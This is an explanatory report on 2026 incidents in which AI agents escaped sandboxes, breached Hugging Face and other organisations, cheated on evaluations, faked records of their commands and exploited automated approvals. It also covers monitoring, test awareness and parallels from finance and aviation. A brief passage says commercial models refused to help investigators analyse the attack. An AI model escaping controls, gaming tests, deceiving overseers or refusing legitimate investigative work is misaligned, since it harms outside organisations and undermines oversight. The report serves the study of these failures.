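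The unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI could have stopped the agents at any time, but for up to three days it did not know that it needed to, which is the problem Wiener described. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise while it was running, and it is now adding one.

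Asking a model what it did would not have been a reliable substitute. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published a week before the alert, reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It defined cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model took to complete its task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The models often failed to admit the cheating afterwards, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

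### Three models in the same simulation

AISI then compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with two older OpenAI models in a simulation where no real person could be affected. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. The cyber classifiers were off again.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI gave stricter instructions that limited the model to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. Unclear wording can't explain all of its behaviour.

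The rate of completed attacks measures ability as well as willingness, so a more able model can have a higher rate without trying more often. A later AISI test with the internet off showed a large difference in ability: Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while Sol never did (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Ability probably doesn't fully explain the September result, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned attack activity in general, including creating fake identities.

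Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. No person reviewed Astra's requests, so the approval step did not work as a check. If a person had been there to refuse, some of the attacks might not have happened. In that respect, Astra could be easier to supervise than Sol, even though it attacked more often.

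In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, complains that the launch announcement left out independent findings to the contrary, although the system card described them.

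Both results could be right, because a model might make fewer mistakes in everyday office work and still go further than its predecessor on a hard cybersecurity problem. OpenAI's result would matter more to a company choosing a model to process invoices, but a company that wants a model to test its network security should worry about AISI's.

### How much can human reviewers catch?

People stopped the worst of the July attacks. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly stopped the attack, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

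We can't infer from one alert maintainer how often maintainers in general would catch such code. Experimenters could measure this by giving reviewers a mix of sound and malicious changes and counting the malicious ones they missed. They could vary the time allowed for each change to measure the effect of time pressure, and vary how rare the malicious changes were to measure over-reliance, in which people trust a system that is usually right and stop checking it properly. The experiments by Anthropic and AISI measured how models behave and did not test how well reviewers catch malicious changes.

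A faster agent can weaken human review by leaving less time for each check. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day and a proper review takes five minutes, one reviewer would need almost 17 hours to check a day's changes. The company could hire two more reviewers, slow the agent down or accept two-minute reviews. The shorter reviews would add little danger per change if people caught nearly as much as in five minutes, but if they missed far more, the check would be weaker even though a person still signed every change.

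### Automating safety research

The same problem affects automated safety research, which can produce far more work than people can inspect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods. At one hour per method, a person would need about 40 working weeks to review them. The researchers, two of whom were working with Anthropic, used AI monitors to check the code and required the agents to write a short paper on each method before seeing the method's result.

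The experiment covered ten known faults of AI models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours. An automatic test rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

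The agents found a method that reduced each of the ten faults, including on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the faults did not disappear. On sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score in the runs that Chen and colleagues used to test its components.

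The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison of people and agents. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could test a method, see its score and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by two points, the best would appear about five points better than it really was. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have produced stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues see the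 result as support for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

They also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which companies may have to do if each model helps to build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a test covering the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. The result is impressive for such a small effort, but the early version had already received some relevant training, and the test covers only those ten faults.

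The automated researchers cheated too, and the monitors caught them in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, since this figure counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues also warn that a more determined cheater might tamper with the scoring.

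Work on measurable faults is probably the easiest part of alignment to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of the rest consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Even if no AI system sabotaged the work, the research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents missed. A company would then believe it had aligned its next model when it hadn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to vague tasks, and they chose their ten faults partly because good tests for them already existed.

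Harder faults could also take longer to study. An agent that needs half an hour to test an idea can test at most 96 in 48 hours. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked for three days, testing 96 ideas one after another would take more than nine months. Safety research could then fall behind capability research even if AI agents did both.

The experiment is still evidence against the view that automation speeds up only the dangerous side of AI research. Gan's results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, and AI agents can apparently make research on well-understood faults much more productive. The agents may do little for faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

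### Behaviour in tests and in actual use

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in actual use. In one version of its blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model said the situation was real in about 107 of 500 samples, and blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of those. It said it was in a test in 324 samples, and blackmailed him in 6.5 percent of those. This suggests that tests may underestimate misbehaviour, although what a model says about its situation may not reflect what drives its actions.

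The error could also go the other way, because an agent that thinks it is playing a hacking game may do things it wouldn't do to real people. AISI could not establish when Mythos 5 understood that its actions in July were real, and found the evidence mixed. It also considers Astra's ability to spot signs of a simulation the main limitation of the September test. Hiding those signs better may not solve the problem for long. In an April 2026 experiment listed among AISI's published work, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite measures to prevent this.

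The AISI results are also limited because Astra was tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Those safeguards are designed to block the behaviour that AISI saw, so the 29.2 percent figure doesn't apply to the version that customers use. It is more relevant to a company's own laboratory, where staff may run models with fewer restrictions, or to cases where the safeguards fail. AISI did not run the same simulation with the safeguards on, which would have shown how much they help.

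Large samples don't make up for a small number of settings. Järviniemi and colleagues collected more than 600,000 samples, but from only 11 settings, some of which were variations on the same story. Anthropic relied on two main scenarios. AISI warns that past incidents help evaluators design tests but can't reveal kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence about rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. If a model did something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, an experiment with 100 runs would have a 99 percent chance of missing it. A company that gave the model 100,000 tasks a day would have about ten such failures daily.

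## AI agents in 2026: incidents and the capacity of human review

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on tens of thousands of AI agents, and about 700 of them attacked a real company. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

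Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet or to other agents, but the sandboxes could all fetch software from the same internal store. Many of the tasks in ExploitGym also turned out to be impossible, which its makers had not intended. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to pass, and the shared store was one of the few things they could reach.

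### Two months of warnings

The trouble began on 12 May, during training, when an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over the store. A security alert followed the next day. Staff traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff then found the unauthorised administrator access, took the store offline and repaired the known flaws. They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed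 testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

OpenAI's repair took about a day, and agents used the rebuilt store to reach the internet again less than 47 hours after it came online. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios asks whether companies' safeguards can keep pace with models that find security weaknesses on their own.

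### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board between 8 and 13 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

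Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. They did not, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the specified flaw. The agents spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

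The agents divided the work among themselves. Some tried to swap the software they had to attack for an easier version, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract a Hugging Face server's own secrets. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines.

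At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on the site. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

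### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but think most were looking for clues about the scorer. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

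The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were labeled as expressing interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. When the models chose one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, but agents with either motive wanted a passing score. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

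The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for data access because it considered this manipulative. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

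OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs behind the research model, it also became more common for the model to probe systems that were off limits. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

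### How people found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged it. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, while agents in a later run were breaking into OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. While cleaning up, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. On 20 July, OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was nine days after the attack began and 23 days after an earlier alert that staff had decided not to act on.

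OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But a monitor is much easier to design for an attack that has already happened than for the next one. An alert in June had failed to stop the tests, so OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

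### Other incidents

The agents that set off the alert on 19 July included some from a different internal model related to GPT-6 Astra. They found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. The agents active that day also broke out of their sandbox through a publicly known flaw and read 956 secrets, such as passwords, from OpenAI's systems.

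Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these incidents on 30 July, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

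On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Case | Capability used | Unintended behaviour | Access granted | Missing or failed check | What ended or exposed it | Harm |
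|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Finding unknown flaws; coordinating hundreds of agents | Attacked a company to pass a test | Sandbox with a shared software store | Staff let the test run on after a June alert and restarted it in July | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face shut out the rest | Stolen credentials, private code and some internal data |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Adapting a known exploit; reusing old keys | Took over machines outside the sandbox | Sandbox with a shared software store | Nobody had removed the earlier agents' keys | A security alert led staff to stop the tests | 956 secrets read; systems rebuilt |
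| Anthropic's tests, from April | Breaking into real networks | Breached outside organisations | Misconfigured tests with real systems in reach | Separation of test targets from real ones | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Three organisations breached; malicious package on 15 systems |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Getting around an internet filter | Queried an outside chatbot | Restricted internet access | The filter | OpenAI stopped the run | Unauthorised contact with an outside service |

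All of these happened during testing or training, as did the UK AI Security Institute's incident in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. So they are evidence about how AI companies handle their most capable models, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or banks that use a finished product with its safeguards on.

### What would have prevented them?

A better check would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If staff had understood in June that agents were cooperating and escaping, they could have kept the tests off until they closed the message board. OpenAI also found that its research model's safeguards were much weaker than those on its products. In preliminary experiments, running a model with the products' instructions and software reduced its tendency to attack outside its task by a factor of more than 100.

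The agents in July did not act independently. One agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, and hundreds followed. That hundredfold reduction would therefore not necessarily have turned 700 attackers into about seven. It might have prevented the attack by removing the first agent, or left one like it to start a smaller attack.

A better-aligned model would also have prevented the attack, because it would have reported that its task was impossible or given up. One agent refused to take part, so the research model could behave this way, but it rarely did.

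The case for a slower pace depends on what OpenAI would have slowed. It restarted testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store. A few more weeks might have been enough for someone to read and understand the messages. If capability had grown more slowly, a weaker model might not have found the unknown flaws that let the agents out. But unless OpenAI had used the extra time to strengthen the sandbox, the same attack could have happened later.

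A check would again have been enough to prevent the incident on 19 July. Slow detection contributed to it, because OpenAI could have removed the earlier agents' keys if it had known about the earlier attack. But a better-aligned model would have left the keys alone, and it is worrying that a second model with different final training used them. The pace of testing also mattered, because ExploitGym was still running six days after Hugging Face had shut out the first agents.

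Anthropic's case looks like the clearest example of a failed check. Correctly configured tests would have kept the models away from real organisations, although a better-aligned model might have stopped when it reached one. A slower pace would have prevented the breaches only if haste had caused the misconfiguration.

The September incident is harder to attribute to carelessness, because an agent got past one of OpenAI's tighter network controls less than four weeks after the company had described them. This time OpenAI stopped the run, and the agent had contacted a chatbot rather than broken into a company. A longer delay before training resumed might have exposed the weak filter, and a model that followed the restriction would not have tried to get around it.

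In each case, a better check or a better-aligned model could have prevented the harm by itself, so it is hard to argue that fast progress was necessary. The incidents fit the multiplier reading better, since more capable agents could do more with each gap people left.

### A sign of worse to come, or poor housekeeping?

Amodei takes the Hugging Face attack as a warning about what a stronger swarm could do. His forecast of six to twelve months, counted from his September essay, ends between March and September 2027. The attack supports only part of that forecast. It shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate a serious attack without anyone asking them to, but not that they would want a botnet. The July agents had a narrow goal, and one of their main coordinators seems to have lost interest once Hugging Face appeared to have no connection to the test.

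More capable agents could have done much more damage, or they might have realised that no scorer was reading their records and that they had already won, and done less. In Amodei's forecast, the degree of misalignment stays constant. Companies are trying to reduce it, but OpenAI's report shows that training can also increase it without anyone noticing.

Security specialists have drawn more ordinary lessons. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the "durable takeaways are older than the headline" and recommends isolating any system that runs untrusted code, giving each account only the access it needs, and watching for misuse of credentials. A company could do all of this however quickly models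 improved.

The details largely support this view. The agents shared one set of credentials for the store, which helped them take it over in June, and staff traced a security alert to the test but let it continue. But OpenAI repaired the store in July, and the agents got out again through another, previously unknown flaw. Ordinary good practice can limit the damage from unknown flaws, but it can't remove them all. The SANS post itself identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

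Both views can be right, because one explains why the agents escaped and the other concerns how much harm an escape might do. Suppose better practice halves the number of escapes per year, while more capable models make each escape ten times as harmful. The expected harm would be five times as large. If better practice instead cut escapes by a factor of 20, the expected harm would fall by half. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument for slowing down is stronger if companies improve their security more slowly than their models improve, and the September incident is only one piece of evidence about that.

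### Can people review what agents produce?

The agents had produced more text than people could read, which made the attack difficult to study, just as it had made the agents difficult to supervise. Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each transcript contained a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 87,000 hours to read them all, or roughly 48 years of full-time work.

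The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used around $400,000 worth of computing. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent they reviewed had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. A reviewing agent suggested that this was less worrying because other agents on the message board had approved it.

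Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their AI reviewers had lied to them, especially since the same model had taken part in the attack. They think a person with enough time would have done better work, but say that an investigation of this size would have been impossible without AI in the time they had.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, when such work would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because commercial AI models refused to process the attackers' commands. Their safeguards against misuse could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

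Outside such emergencies, software development provides the best evidence on whether people can keep up, because developers already use AI heavily and keep records of their changes. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers whose output rose to 2.09 times its baseline. The revert rate, or how often developers later undo a change, stayed flat. If reviewers had approved the extra work without checking it, we would expect developers to have undone more of it later.

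A flat revert rate still means more faults in total. If developers reverted 2 percent of changes before and after, a team that used to make 1,000 changes and revert 20 would now make 2,090 and revert about 42. Reverts also record only the faults that somebody noticed. Ordinary bugs tend to show up when a program fails, but a deliberately hidden weakness might not. If reviewers had the same total time as before, they could spend less than half as long on each change, and they might catch the ordinary bugs while missing the sabotage. The result is good evidence that quality control can survive a doubling of output, but weak evidence about a misaligned model that is trying to hide something from reviewers.

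Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. At the top of that range, developers did a little over twice as much coding for each release as they did without AI. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that downloads did not rise correspondingly either.

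The gap between coding and releases could mean that human checks are working. People still decide what to release, and they may be holding back code they have not had time to test. Much of the additional code may also have been experiments or small edits that nobody intended to publish. If review is the bottleneck, it protects users for now but gives companies a strong reason to automate it. A manager who sees code piling up may hire more reviewers or let an AI approve the changes, and we can't tell from the gap which option companies will choose.

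Neither study tested whether people could catch a misaligned model, but both show that faster production does not necessarily overwhelm people immediately. Wijk and colleagues had a much harder task, because agents had produced the material over a few days with nobody reviewing it, and some of the agents had tried to falsify their records.

### Models that are harder to monitor

If people can't read everything, they need software to pick out what matters. OpenAI's most important software for this is an AI monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes down before acting. The company wants these monitors to cover all work in which a model can use tools, and to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.

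In July, the agents' chain of thought was unusually informative. They wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, apparently because they assumed it would not read their reasoning. The records of their actions were less reliable. At least 7 percent of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied had faked some commands, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

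OpenAI has since reported that Astra is less monitorable, meaning that developers are less able to see what it is doing and why. This matters because OpenAI's claim that it would have caught the July attack depends on reading the agents' reasoning. If less of a stronger model's reasoning is visible, the same monitor will miss more, and the danger could grow even if the model were no more misaligned than its predecessor.

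The decline supports slowing down if researchers need time to find other ways of monitoring models. It could also support a narrower response, in which companies refuse to use a model for sensitive work until they can monitor it properly, but continue to develop models that pass. A model may also become harder to monitor because it can do more without writing down its steps, which leaves the monitor with less to read even if the model isn't hiding anything.

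OpenAI could have said nothing about this. Its report is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it also makes OpenAI look worse than a company that did not publish its results or never measured its models' monitorability.

### What companies choose to disclose

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The problem is therefore not confined to one company, but evidence from incidents can't establish how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases companies missed or kept private, or how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

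Someone could honestly argue that misbehaviour in the Hugging Face attack was rare or that it was almost universal, depending on which agents they counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were only 6 percent of them. Most agents may have behaved well, or may never have found the board. But among those that had been on it for several hours before the attack, more than nine in ten joined in.

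Lists of public incidents can make checks on AI agents look either less or more effective than they are. Attacks on outsiders are harder to conceal than attacks on a company's own systems, and they are more newsworthy than alerts that worked, so these lists probably omit many successful checks. They also omit anything that nobody detected, which could include the most skilful deception.

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and agreed on the list of questions with them. It could also redact any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the days around the attack. They did not assess the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. So no outsider in this investigation tested the claim that today's monitoring would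 have caught the attack in time.

Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly open. It invited the investigators back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that they chose some wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

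A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the online forum LessWrong argued that this was not good enough, and called for a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The commenter also suggested that lawmakers consider requiring such investigations after serious incidents. Another proposal is to embed evaluators inside AI companies, with access close to an employee's.

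METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither with the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. They could read what its agents had written in July, but they could not put the model back in the same situation and test whether it would still attack Hugging Face if told that no scorer would read its records.

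## Earlier automation failures in markets and aircraft

Investigators in finance and aviation are usually better placed than Wijk and colleagues were, because they have legal access to records and study software that follows fixed rules. They have documented several cases in which an automated system did the wrong thing faster than people could respond, as Wiener had warned.

### The Flash Crash

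On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The staffs of two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of their summary.

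Traders were already nervous about Greek debt that day, and fewer buyers than usual were waiting. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm that was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

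High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling heavily, and soon they were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose. Under its 9 percent rule, 27,000 trades would require about 2,400 more sales, even if hardly anyone new was buying. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes and then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

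At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The algorithm went on selling until about 2:51, but by then there were enough buyers.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp fall so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each pause was sensible by itself, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had no serious buyers left. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

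The same mutual fund company had made another very large sale within the previous year. It did some of that trading by hand and used algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May the company sold the same number in 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast. The comparison suggests that speed mattered, but the May market was also more fragile, and the company had dropped its check on the price.

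*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records of individual trades to show that high-frequency traders, who received much of the blame for the crash, did not cause it but made it worse. When prices began to fall, these traders took the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could react.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading for a set time once prices have moved too far. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening. The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in May 2010, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger them. The SEC therefore approved new ones for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five.

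The five-second pause in E-Mini trading is the best evidence for circuit breakers, though it is only one case and prices might have recovered without it. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend more short pauses. Others were doubtful, including the trader Joe Saluzzi, who in Euromoney's *Markets* blamed the crash on the structure of the market and predicted that it would happen again.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2015) studied the American trading pauses introduced after the crash. It found that the mere possibility of a pause changed how traders behaved, which the paper counts as a safeguard. Pauses also interrupted runs of rising or falling prices. But prices became more volatile after a pause, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

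A badly designed circuit breaker can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before the market reached the next threshold. The regulator suspended the rule that week.

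Circuit breakers halted all US stock trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed without chaos, but on three of those days prices ended lower than when the pause began. A pause can correct a fall caused by machines reacting to one another, but it can't do much about a fall caused by bad news. Similarly, a waiting period for a new AI model would help only if assessors could learn something useful in that time.

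### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new code to replace Power Peg but missed one of the eight servers. The new code used the same on-off setting as Power Peg. Customers' orders on 1 August therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders because its count no longer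 worked.

Knight Capital's faulty trading system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. At one trade a second, it would have made only 2,700. The SEC describes speed as multiplying the harm from an error, writing that without appropriate controls it "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight lacked several checks. No second technician reviewed the installation, though the SEC thinks a simple double-check could have prevented the losses. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error, but staff did not generally read such messages. Senior staff then saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders.

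Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. An automatic stop could have acted that quickly, but a person could not have. Staff eventually tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this activated Power Peg on those too.

The safe response was to disconnect the system before trying to understand the problem, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for checking a severe alert.

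The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the agency's market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, enforced its limits and responded to incidents. The rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, had applied for more than a year before the accident. Knight's staff had concluded that the company complied, but they had not considered whether the system that sent its orders might malfunction. After an earlier error cost nearly $7.5 million, Knight had fixed that fault without considering whether similar ones were possible.

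### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both had a new control called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The most detailed American account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

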